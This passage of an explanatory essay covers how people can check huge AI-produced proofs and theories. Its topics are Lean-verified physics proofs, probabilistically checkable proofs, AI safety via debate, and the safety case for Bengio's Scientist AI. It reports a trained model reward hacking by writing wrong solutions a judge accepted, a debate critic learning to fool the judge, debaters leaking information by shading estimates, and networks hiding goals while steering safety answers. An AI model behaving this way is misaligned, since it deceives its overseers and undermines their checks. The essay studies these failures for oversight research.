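On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied and published the Lean code, which was about a million lines long, as many lines as there are statements in the running example. The physicists had checked that the Lean version matched the problem, but they had not followed the whole argument. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147 pages, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported.

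Even that limited check found a fault. Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote on 25 November 2026, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that for a problem like this one a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory constructed is Yang–Mills theory. Lean had accepted it because its proof was valid. The physicists wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work it built on.

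The argument continued after the committee's approval. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem rules out this sort of proof. The description excludes "weak existence", which is, roughly, showing that a series of approximations must have some limit without establishing enough about what the limit is like. Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the description with Edward Witten, sits on the committee, and Witten has called the proof a "very important milestone". The dispute is over whether the theorem answers the question, so neither side needs to doubt the Lean code.

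The committee released everything it held on 25 November, but defended its earlier decision to check first. It marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew of. By then the delay had lost some of its purpose, because other groups had started using AI agents to derive their own explanations from the Lean code within hours of the code's release.

### How machine proofs differ from human ones

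Some of the complaints about readability may only reflect haste. But researchers have also measured differences between machine-written and human proofs.

In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library with mathlib, looking at the detailed proofs that Lean checks. One measure was how much shorter a proof is because it proves repeated pieces once and refers back to them. OpenAI's proofs achieve 31 percent of the possible saving, and mathlib's achieve 73 percent. If full reuse would shorten a 1,000-line proof to 500 lines, those rates would leave 845 and 635 lines. In proofs that don't use Lean's automatic tools, the rates are 55 and 86 percent.

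Aryal also found that 40 percent of OpenAI's proofs are larger with their intermediate claims than without them, against 13 percent of mathlib's. Readers usually treat an intermediate claim as a sign that something important has happened, so unnecessary claims could mislead them about a proof's structure. These measurements give some support to Yu and Jia's suspicion that machine proofs would be hard to summarise because they lack such structure. But people polish mathlib for reuse, so part of the gap may reflect the difference between finished mathematics and first drafts. Aryal also found that OpenAI's proofs are longer mostly because they use more automation.

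Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* and recorded what each proof cited. To compare two lists of citations, they divided the number of items the lists shared by the number of distinct items across both. On this scale, where 1 means the lists are identical, three runs of the same model scored 0.68 against one another and 0.37 against the human proofs. About 40 percent of the models' citations went to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13 percent in the human text.

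The models tend to build each argument from the foundations when they could have cited a later theorem. Some of the difference comes from citation habits, though, because the human text uses many definitions without citing them. In about two thirds of the proofs by the model that Li and colleagues ran three times, the reasoning followed the human proof and only the citations were more or less detailed. The study's only human baseline is an English translation of Euclid, so it can't show how much two human authors would differ.

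Gamburd observes that people could presumably still read the 166 pages on Navier–Stokes if they took the trouble, but he expects future proofs that nobody could follow in a lifetime. He expects this because developers train AI systems on whether a proof checker accepts their proofs, and clarity doesn't affect that result.

### The check that reading used to include

Before proof assistants, a referee who followed a proof line by line had to understand the objects in it, and would probably notice if the theorem didn't answer the question people wanted answered. Kallel and El Louadi argue that when Lean replaces this reading, the check is lost too. Someone must now judge what the statement means as a separate task, without the reward of learning a new technique from the proof. Meanwhile, the number of claimed results is growing. OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 per problem on running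 its model for the August results, but the number of people who can read a definition of a von Neumann algebra in Lean stays about the same.

They also argue that no tool can do this job completely. A machine can check that a formal statement matches an informal question only if someone first puts the question into formal language, and then it is unclear whether that version matches the question. The regress stops only when a person judges that some formal text means what people intended. The argument goes back to the philosopher James Fetzer, who wrote in 1988 that proving things about a program can't establish how a physical machine will behave.

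There is weaker evidence that the events of 2026 happened because people could no longer read proofs line by line. Kallel and El Louadi contrast the unit-distance result, which mathematicians absorbed quickly, with the Connes result, which they didn't. But a schoolchild can understand a question about points one unit apart, while the Connes conjecture takes years of training. The mathematicians in May also had early access, and only one of the ten August results led to the long dispute that Kallel and El Louadi describe. The Yang–Mills case is better evidence, because experts did look and found that the certified theorem fell short.

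Careful reading has also let errors of meaning through. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing shows that within a ball of radius r the density is at most

π/√18 + c/r

for some constant c. The intended statement needs one value of c that works for every packing, but the proof allowed c to depend on the packing. The difference came to light in 2017, in one of the most carefully executed formal proofs ever made.

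AI may speed up this checking even if it can't finish it. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether the Lean code was faithful to Lemma 8.6, it found the missing derivative and the lines of code responsible in under three and a half minutes. They had pointed it to the right lemma, and they checked the answer themselves. The regress argument shows that a person must make the final judgment, but AI can still help that person find problems.

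### What carries over to theories about the world

Mathematicians can cut their reading by a factor of 379 because nearly everything in a formal proof follows from axioms they already accept. A theory of medicine has no such axioms. It has to assume claims like the one about liver damage in patients over seventy. A program can certify that other statements follow from these claims, but nobody can certify that the claims themselves are true.

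How much people still have to check then depends on how much of the theory is derived. Suppose nine tenths of the million statements follow from the rest and a computer has checked every derivation. People would have to judge the remaining 100,000 basic statements. Reading them would take about 1,670 hours, but if checking each one against the medical literature took an hour, judging them all would take one expert nearly fifty years.

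Contradictions in a theory make even a certificate of derivation unreliable. In ordinary logic, including Lean's, anything follows from a contradiction. The kernel bug in July was so serious because a proof of one falsehood would have given a proof of everything. If two basic statements of the medical theory contradict each other, a program could correctly certify that a deadly dose is safe. Mathematicians have strong reasons to trust that Lean's axioms are consistent, but nobody could have such reasons for a million assumptions about the human body.

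Probabilities are also difficult to check. Lean could check the arithmetic behind a 12 percent risk of liver damage, but not whether the explanation had left out a fact that would change that figure.

Kallel and El Louadi recommend that formal proofs use definitions from a vetted library wherever one exists, and they point out that a program can list all the others. This approach carries over well to theories. Developers could make the AI use terms from an established vocabulary such as SNOMED CT, then list every term it has defined for itself. At a minute each, one person could read 5,000 of these definitions in about 83 hours, and would come across the thirty-day definition of "harm".

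People would also have to make sure they were reading the version the computer had checked. If an AI wrote its theory in plain English for reviewers and in formal notation for the checker, the two could differ, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and Lean code do. A doctor might approve a sentence about "patients with liver damage" while the formal version covered only patients with a raised enzyme level. Developers could reduce this risk by using a fixed program to generate the English from the formal text, although the result would probably be dull.

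Better translation can't solve a problem that Woit raises in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. In mathematics, he writes, a Lean proof of something new and important is a sign that a machine-written paper contains something worthwhile, but a paper about physical theory has no such sign. OpenAI described one of its constructions as a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles and forces. Woit replies that it has no Higgs field, the part of the Standard Model that gives many particles their mass, so it can't describe the particles we observe. A correct formal proof that the construction exists would not change that.

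## Can a few well-chosen fragments be enough?

Lean has to check every step of a proof, and a reviewer who samples 3,000 of a million statements will almost certainly miss a single wrong one. Computer scientists know two ways to catch such an error with very little reading. In one, the author rewrites the proof in a code that spreads any error over much of the text, so a machine can detect it by checking a few random places. In the other, a rival AI points to the error and a judge checks only that part.

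### Proofs that a machine can check in a few places

The first method is called a probabilistically checkable proof. A simple code shows how it works. To encode the three-bit message 101, the author writes a table with one entry for every selection of its bits. The entry is 1 if the selected bits add up to an odd number and 0 otherwise.

| Selected bits | Entry for message 101 | Entry for message 111 |
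|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 1 |
| First and second | 1 | 0 |
| First and third | 0 | 0 |
| Second and third | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1 |

The two messages differ in one bit, but their tables differ in half of the entries. This is true for messages of any length.

The checker first has to make sure that the author's table encodes some message. Let f(x) be the entry for selection x, and let x + y be the selection of bits that are in x or y but not in both. Every genuine table satisfies

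f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

where 1 + 1 counts as 0, because a bit in both selections cancels out. The checker picks x and y at random, reads three entries and sees whether the equation holds. If the author would have to change 5 percent of the entries to make the table genuine, each test fails at least 5 percent of the time. A hundred tests, which read 300 entries, will therefore expose the table 99.4 percent of the time, however large it is. A table with only a handful of wrong entries will probably pass, but it does no harm. Only one genuine table is that close to it, and the checker can work around a wrong entry f(x) by adding f(r) and f(x + r) for a random r.

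The checker then has to test whether the message is right. In the ring of 1,000 statements described earlier, each statement makes two neighbouring facts equal, except the last, which makes two facts differ. Suppose the author claims the ring is consistent, assigns 0 or 1 to every fact, and encodes the 1,000 values as a table. The checker can write each statement as an equation, so that "fact 1 equals fact 2" becomes "fact 1 + fact 2 = 0", and add up a random selection of these equations. The left-hand side of the total is the sum of some of the facts, which is a single entry in the table.

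If the author's values break even one statement, the total comes out wrong half the time. The ring is contradictory, so any values break at least one statement, and ten such tests miss the contradiction only about one time in 1,000. Statements that join facts with "or" need a second table, for products of facts, but the idea is the same.

This table would have 2^1,000 entries, which nobody could write down. In 1991 László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy used codes based on polynomials to make the rewritten proof only slightly longer than the original. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed that a checker needs to read only a constant number of bits, however long the proof is. The limits on sampling that Bogdanov and colleagues proved don't apply to proofs rewritten this way.

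The method requires a formal claim, because the checker has to turn it into equations. The author has to do the encoding and fix the result before the checker randomly picks which places to read. A machine has to run the test, since a person would learn nothing about medicine from reading 300 entries of the table. Passing the test shows only that the theory is consistent or that a conclusion follows from it, which Lean can also show.

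### Checking claims that rest on evidence

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain the problem with claims that depend on human judgment or an outside database. Methods that check a calculation from a few fragments need a complete mathematical description of it, and nobody has one for a lawyer deciding whether a contract clause is sound. Other researchers have proved that no general method can avoid this problem. If the result depends on every one of the lawyer's answers being right, the checker has to check every answer.

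Chen and colleagues found two cases in which a few checks are enough. The first is a calculation whose result stays the same when a small share of the human answers are wrong. Suppose a result depends on 500 statements and would change only if more than 5 percent of them were wrong. A machine-checked proof can cover the calculation, and a person can check 60 of the statements at random. If enough of them are wrong to change the result, the person will find a wrong one about 95 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues think it is natural to ask for this robustness, because people make mistakes anyway, and they suggest creating it by asking several people and taking the majority answer. The second case is a database with a strong algebraic structure, like the polynomial codes, for which a single look-up is enough.

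*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies a related idea to a conversation with one AI. The user accepts a claim only because it has passed a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. The AI's answers can influence which question comes next, so the limit has to hold however the conversation goes.

None of this helps with a critical error, which changes the result by itself.

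### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the second method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, and a person who could not answer it alone decides who wins. Developers train both AIs to win, in the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

Suppose one AI defends a theory of one million statements in which one dose is wrong. A critic says the error is in the second half, then in the first half of that half, and so on. Twenty halvings are enough to reach a single statement, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. A judge then checks that statement. If the theory has no errors, a critic who invents one will end up at a statement the judge finds correct.

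The splits are more useful for claims about how statements combine, because a critic who knows which dose is wrong could name it at once. If the defender says that a drug's risk is 12 percent, it must also say which two intermediate results give that figure. The critic disputes one of them, the defender breaks that one down, and eventually they disagree about something small enough for the judge to settle.

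Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little a judge has to read. One debater writes down every step of a calculation, and the other points to a step that doesn't follow. For a calculation with s steps, the judge reads the location of the disputed step, which takes log₂ s bits, then the step's result and its two inputs:

bits read ≤ log₂ s + 3

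For a million steps, the judge needs to read about 23 bits. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, any judge must read at least log₂ n bits, and choosing at random what to read hardly helps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that a judge who reads this little can settle every question that debate can settle. These include problems that would take a computer astronomically long to solve but only a moderate amount of memory.

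The results assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one always finds the bad step. Real debaters would not.

### A flaw that neither side can find

*Debate update* (December 2020) describes debates in which the honest debater can't find the flaw in the opponent's argument. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had seen it in debates they ran.

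Suppose a dishonest debater gives an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side can tell which. Even if the honest debater knows the conclusion is false, they can only guess which step is wrong. The guess will miss 999 times in 1,000, and the judge will then look at a sound step and rule for the dishonest side. Judges can't solve this by rejecting every long argument in which each step is slightly doubtful, because many correct arguments look the same.

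*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from arithmetic. A debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number has factors, but it doesn't reveal them, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The dishonest debater splits the range of possible factors in two and claims that neither half contains one. The honest debater knows this is false but can't tell which half contains a factor, and has the same problem at every later split.

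Critics of an empirical theory would often be in this position, as astronomers were with Mercury's orbit.

An earlier repair had the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) showed that the honest side can then always win with a reasonable amount of computing, even against an opponent that uses far more. But for a large theory, the full argument could be too long even for an AI to write.

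### Prover-estimator debate

In the 2025 design, one AI, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, gives the probability that each is true instead of having to find the flaw. The prover must then pick a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with that subclaim, and in the last round a person judges what remains. The prover's reward for predicting the estimator's errors depends on how large the errors are.

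Faced with the flawed 1,000-step argument, the estimator can say that exactly one step is wrong and that it could be any of them. It gives each step a probability of 99.9 percent and the whole argument a probability of zero. If the prover picks a step and says that 99.9 percent is too low, it gains 0.001 when the step is right and loses 0.999 when it is the flawed one. As the prover doesn't know which step is flawed, its average gain is

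0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

so hiding the flaw earns it nothing.

But a dishonest estimator could give the same reply to a sound argument. The honest prover knows that every step is right, but can show only that each estimate is 0.1 percentage points too low. It gains 0.001, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the prover can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small errors in its subclaims. If each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, then an argument is ρ-stable when

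P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

In the 1,000-step argument, an error probability of 0.001 at each step can be enough to make the conclusion certain to fail, so ρ is 1,000. Now suppose a claim rests on a majority of 600 clinical trials, and 400 support it. A hundred of the 400, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is only 4.

If the prover can't find a stable argument, it loses even when its claim is true. The design is then less useful but still safe, because an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover whether or not the argument is stable.

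The guarantee has other limits too:

- It holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about any one of them.
- The honest prover has to know the answer to every subclaim it uses.
- The estimator may need much more computing than the prover. The proven bound includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round, which is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten.
- The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected the mistake, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

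The 2025 paper also considers how to handle arguments that can't be made stable. A mathematical proof depends on every step, while a conclusion from noisy evidence usually doesn't. If all important claims were of one kind or the other, developers could require Lean proofs for the mathematics and use debate for the rest. That would suit a theory where a computer checks the derivations and people have to judge the evidence.

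### How many human judgments does a debate need?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), by the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen, then introduced a simpler design. The first AI breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second AI can object that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case the first AI loses. Otherwise, the second AI picks a subclaim at random, with more important subclaims more likely to be picked, and the debate continues there. The second AI needs to know how the parts of the argument fit together, but not where the flaw is.

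Suppose the first AI says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, but the claim is false because most of the papers don't support it. At least 17 of the 66 must have been miscounted, so checking one at random finds an error at least a quarter of the time. If the AI says that only 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single miscounted paper is enough to remove the majority. The critic would have to check all 50 to rule that out, so it objects instead.

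With d levels of subclaims, a false answer loses at least once in every ρ^d debates on average. If each claim in a theory rests on 99 others, there are 970,299 statements three levels down, about as many as in the running example. When ρ is 4, a false answer loses at least one debate in 64, so 190 debates give a 95 percent chance of catching it. Each debate ends with one human judgment. Even if each judgment takes an expert an hour, the 190 debates require about five weeks of work, compared with a year and a half for judging 3,000 random statements.

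Li and colleagues also prove that no design that learns about human judgment only by asking people questions can do much better. In this example, a judge needs at least 58 answers to be right 95 percent of the time. For the 1,000-step argument, a false conclusion might lose only one debate in 1,000, so catching it with the same confidence would take about 3,000 debates, which would be slower than reading all 1,000 steps.

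Unfortunately, claims about safety tend to resemble the 1,000-step argument. A plan is safe only if every route to harm is closed, so one mistake about one route can make the conclusion false. With 20 routes this is manageable, because a randomly chosen route has a one-in-20 chance of being the open one. With 10,000, reviewers would have to check most of them. These designs reject any argument that a critical error could overturn, instead of looking for the error. That is sensible for a guardrail as long as it doesn't end up blocking nearly everything.

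Reducing ρ takes several lines of evidence for each claim, and everyone has to agree in advance on how to combine them. If the rule is that a majority of papers settles the matter, debate can establish what the majority found but can't reveal that most of the papers share a bias.

### What happens with real judges

The early debate experiments were encouraging mainly when the debaters knew something that the judge didn't. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate could beat a single AI adviser when the debaters had a text hidden from the judge, because they quoted the relevant passages. The gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic, where stronger models debated and weaker ones judged.

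Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people as well as AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific developments, such as mirror life, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The 507 human judges were not experts, and Carro and colleagues arranged that about half began with a false belief about the topic. The judges chose between two statements before and after the debate, so guessing would give 50 percent:

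| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, voting after a debate, with confident votes counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| People, after questioning one AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, after a debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
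| Gemma-3-4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People did better with debate but not with the single adviser. However, the 507 people were split across five versions of the experiment, so the margin of error for each is about ten points, and 57.6 percent may not be better than guessing. Confidence was a useful signal, since people who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate were right 75 percent of the time, though they made only about a quarter of the judgments. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant, but Claude Sonnet 4's loss could be chance.

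Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level for much longer. Training with the correct answers gave 77.3 percent. The critic raised the peak only slightly, but lasting accuracy matters more when there is no answer key to show when to stop training.

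The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques kept getting longer, and it won nearly every debate, including those about correct solutions. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a real flaw. Kenton and colleagues cite another 2026 study that found debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

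The main promise of debate for a large theory is that debaters can follow a long argument down through many splits to one statement. Neither experiment tested this, and we still don't know whether real models can do it well.

Judges may also respond to how debaters present the facts. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests this with prompts that fix each turn's evidence and conclusion while varying the style. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that even a correct verdict leaves debaters a good deal of freedom. For example, a debater could honestly win an argument about one drug while choosing examples that make a rival drug look dangerous. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater shades its estimates by amounts too small to affect who wins, and the information it passes to the judge this way can grow in proportion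 to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest having the critic look for small deviations that persist over many rounds, which reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it.

### Claims with no argument to debate

A debate has to end in something the judge can settle. Many statements in a theory about the world don't break down into steps that lead there:

- Some rest on a measurement. The debaters can trace "this compound damages the liver in patients over seventy" to a trial and check the figures, but if they disagree about whether the trial recorded the injuries properly, more argument may not help. Someone may have to repeat the trial.
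- Some summarise a weak pattern in millions of records. Each record adds almost nothing, so no single one is decisive. This is good for stability, but the judge would have to trust the calculation that combined them. The fitted parameters of a small predictor, if the theory includes any, are similar.
- Some claim that nothing is missing, such as "no other cause affects this risk". A critic who knows about the enzyme deficiency can refute this at once, which is a real advantage over asking the system to explain itself. But if neither side knows of another cause, neither can show that there isn't one.
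- Some depend on what people value or what a word should mean, such as whether an injury after thirty days counts as "harm". A debate could bring the definition to the judge's attention, but it can't prove which definition is right.

Debaters also bring their own beliefs to such questions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions, to which neither the judge nor the debaters had a correct answer, and let the models choose which side to defend. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. That helps the judge if their beliefs are sound, but two copies of the same model will usually have the same mistaken beliefs. If both believe that a nerve agent is a harmless solvent, the critic has no reason to point the judge to that claim.

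## Does partial inspection still support the safety case for a theory-outputting AI?

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft. The British defence standard for safety cases calls for a case that is comprehensible as well as valid, but only the argument has to be comprehensible, not every part of the machine. A theory too large to read in full therefore doesn't rule out a good safety case, as long as each claim in the case is supported in some other way.

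The safety case for a theory-outputting AI rests on five claims: the system pursues no goals of its own, its theory is accurate where people use it, its inference machine follows the theory, its outputs contain nothing dangerous to act on, and people would notice if any of these failed.

| Claim | Did it depend on reading the theory? | Inspection that bears on it | Failure that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
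| The system pursues no goals | Hardly; the argument rests on how developers train it | Local explanations, which might mention a goal | A goal that the system never puts into words |
| The theory is accurate where people use it | Partly; a reader still has to judge each statement against evidence | Spot-checks for the average, queries for the cases in use | A critical error, a missing cause or a misleading definition |
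| The inference machine follows the theory | No | Queries with known answers, held-back simulations, coherence checks | Errors in rare cases, or in cases that an opponent looks for |
| The outputs contain nothing dangerous to act on | Yes for the whole theory, less for a single answer | Queries about harm, summaries, debate | Harm by a route that no reviewer understands |
| People would notice a failure | Yes, mostly | Planted errors, which show how much reviewers miss | Any kind of failure that nobody thought to plant |

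Reading mattered least for the inference machine, since even a reader who knew the whole theory couldn't work out its answers. It mattered most for the last two claims, which include a claim of absence, and as the way people expected to find out if the other claims were false.

### LawZero's design no longer writes the theory out

In the February 2025 design, a network writes out candidate theories and an inference machine learns to answer questions from them. Later versions rely less on written theories. *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (Bengio, 2025) describes a network that estimates probabilities using reasoning graphs, in which a neural network writes the causal mechanisms as code. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into an estimator, which gives probabilities, and a generator, which proposes hypotheses. Knowledge about causes stays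 implicit in the estimator until the generator puts the relevant parts into words. The paper calls these written parts "interpretable fragments of a world model".

In their formal paper of July 2026, Bengio and colleagues write that a causal model of everything the system can be asked about "cannot be an explicit list" of equations. They treat it as a program that takes a statement and returns the mechanism behind it. Developers train the network to approximate the ideal answer that these causal models define, but the paper describes no step at which the system writes out a causal model in full.

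So LawZero's current safety case doesn't rest on an explicit theory, although Fornasiere and colleagues still hope to give the system a full causal world model eventually. Without an explicit theory, auditors don't have a million statements to sample or summarize. They could ask the system for a million statements and save them, but the estimator wouldn't use that file to answer questions, so auditors are left with queries and local explanations.

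There is a serious argument that partial inspection is enough. Patients don't need to review everything their surgeon knows, as long as she is right when she is sure, admits doubt when she isn't, and can answer questions. If people can trust the system's confident answers, as Bengio argues, a guardrail that blocks whatever the system is unsure about would reduce usefulness but not safety. More computing power would also bring the answers closer to the ideal, whereas a bigger theory is harder to read.

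The argument is weakest on how people would know that a particular system has reached this state. The 2026 paper proves that confident mistakes become vanishingly rare with enough training, but the proof assumes that the network's answers converge on the ideal ones for the questions people ask. An auditor would most want evidence for that assumption. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) fairly calls the paper "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". Surgeons also earn trust through a record of operations with known results, but such a record can't establish very low failure rates in a reasonable time.

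### The claim that the system has no goals

This claim rests mainly on two features of the training. First, the developers label the data so that the system can tell facts from things people have said. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat enters the data as "this page claimed that the Earth is flat", and the system has to estimate separately whether the Earth is flat as part of explaining why someone wrote that. Second, the system is trained to explain human text rather than imitate it, so it is less likely to pick up human drives than a language model trained to imitate the text.

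The other feature, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, is that training never rewards an answer for what happens after its release. If a system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A system rewarded for forecasts that come true in this way could learn to cause the events it predicts. Scientist AI would train on a fixed set of past data, so it would get no such reward.

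Training could still produce a dangerous system by accident. The 2026 paper limits the chance of this with a short inequality:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Networks with random starting weights can be sorted into groups by how well they fit the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

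Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot could gradually damage the mental health of 100 users, but only if the guardrail watching it misjudges 100 critical moments for each user. If each misjudgment had an independent 1 percent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They say that this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure depends heavily on independence. If the guardrail has learned that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, that one false belief could produce all 10,000 misjudgments. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's appendix that dangerous networks could be much less rare if harmful mistakes lie in directions that training hardly penalises.

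Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could train many networks and search them for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

Local explanations give some extra support. A system with a hidden goal would have to either mention it in its explanations or keep giving mutually consistent wrong answers, which training penalises. But Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could hold beliefs it never states, and might give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They describe this problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge, as only partly solved.

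The theorem leaves out honest mistakes, so it doesn't cover critical errors, which are also the hardest to find with spot-checks, queries and summaries. Support for the claim about goals can't replace the missing support for the claim about accuracy.

The 2026 argument may not apply to the first guardrails. It is about a network that doesn't start from a pre-trained language model, but in the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues would build a short-term guardrail by further training an existing frontier model. Such a guardrail could still be useful, but people would have to judge it by its results.

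### Advice to scientists who test it first

The drug company that uses a theory to choose 100 of 10,000 compounds might test those 100 on cells, then animals, then a few volunteers. If the stages don't tend to miss the same compounds, and each catches 80 percent of the harmful ones that reach it, only 0.8 percent of the harmful compounds get through all three. The company needs a theory that chooses better than its present method, and it will know whether the theory does so after a few hundred tests.

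The tests may share a blind spot. If every stage lasts less than thirty days, all three will miss the late injuries that the thirty-day definition of "harm" leaves out. Scientists can guard against this by designing the tests without the system's help, or at least without its definitions.

Testing also answers part of an objection to the whole design. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on an online forum, argues that a system that never acts can't learn what causes what, since the same correlations can come from different causes. A commenter replied that a few assumptions help a lot, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The training data would also include the results of past experiments. When two theories fit all the data equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues say, the system would average over them and not seek an experiment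 to decide between them. That leaves it uncertain about untried treatments, but in this use the scientists run the experiment.

The claim that the outputs are safe to act on is harder to support. The same post gives a hypothetical example in which someone asks how to cure cancer and gets a list of steps that includes building an AI agent. If the system only gives probabilities, a dangerous step can enter the plan only if something proposes it. But the generator proposes hypotheses, and Fornasiere and colleagues don't hold it to the same safety standard as the estimator, reasoning that the estimator will judge whatever it produces.

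They suggest two rules for a public version. Users could ask only about facts, not about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD. Another copy of the system would filter out requests likely to cause serious harm. A question such as "does compound A react with compound B to give compound C?" passes both rules, and a patient user could work out a synthesis from a few dozen such questions. Preventing this depends on the filter recognising the pattern across many questions that each look harmless.

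When the company knows and supervises the scientists, misuse is less of a worry and most mistakes show up in the laboratory. Partial inspection is then probably enough, except for the few experiments that would be dangerous to run even once.

### A guardrail has to be right before anything happens

A guardrail has no such tests behind it. When it mistakenly approves an agent's action, the action goes ahead and people find out from the damage.

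The 2026 paper gives the guardrail a precise rule. Let p₁ be the estimated probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer, and p₀ the probability if it withholds the answer. The guardrail withholds the answer when

ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the developers choose. The same comparison can judge an agent's action. If an action raises the probability of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, the left side is 0.69, so a guardrail with α at 0.1 would block it.

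Small increases in risk can pass the guardrail and add up. An action that raises the odds of harm by 5 percent scores 0.05, and the guardrail allows it. A hundred such actions, each raising the odds by another 5 percent, would take the probability of harm from 0.1 percent to about 12 percent. Bengio and colleagues point this out and say that a real deployment would need some way to link the risk of each action to the total, such as a budget shared among all the actions. A total budget of 0.1 for 100 actions would allow only 0.001 for each. The current language models that Potash tested gave probabilities that were typically off by 0.2 or more on this scale, even when their answers agreed. Errors may partly cancel when a guardrail subtracts one estimate from another, but it would still have to detect increases hundreds of times smaller than the errors.

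The design handles ambiguous words better. If the system is 90 percent sure that "harm" means injury within thirty days, but gives a 10 percent chance that it also includes later injuries, it should average over both readings. Suppose a plan is safe on the first reading and has a 40 percent chance of causing harm on the second. The average chance of harm is 4 percent, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 1 percent would stop the plan. Averaging protects people from a bad definition as long as the system hasn't settled on it.

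Averaging the theories' risk estimates protects people less well if an unlikely but alarming theory turns out to be correct. If a theory with 95 percent of the weight puts the risk at 0.1 percent, and one with 5 percent of the weight puts it at 15 percent, the average is 0.85 percent and the plan goes ahead. In a 2024 paper, Bengio and several colleagues proposed searching for theories that are both plausible and cautious, and blocking the action if one of them predicts too much harm. In this example, their method would use the 15 percent estimate. This is a strong idea for safety, but it needs a sensible cut-off for plausibility, because someone could write down a very unlikely theory that predicts disaster for almost any action. The method is also easier to carry out when the system has explicit theories to search through, which is a reason to regret the move away from them.

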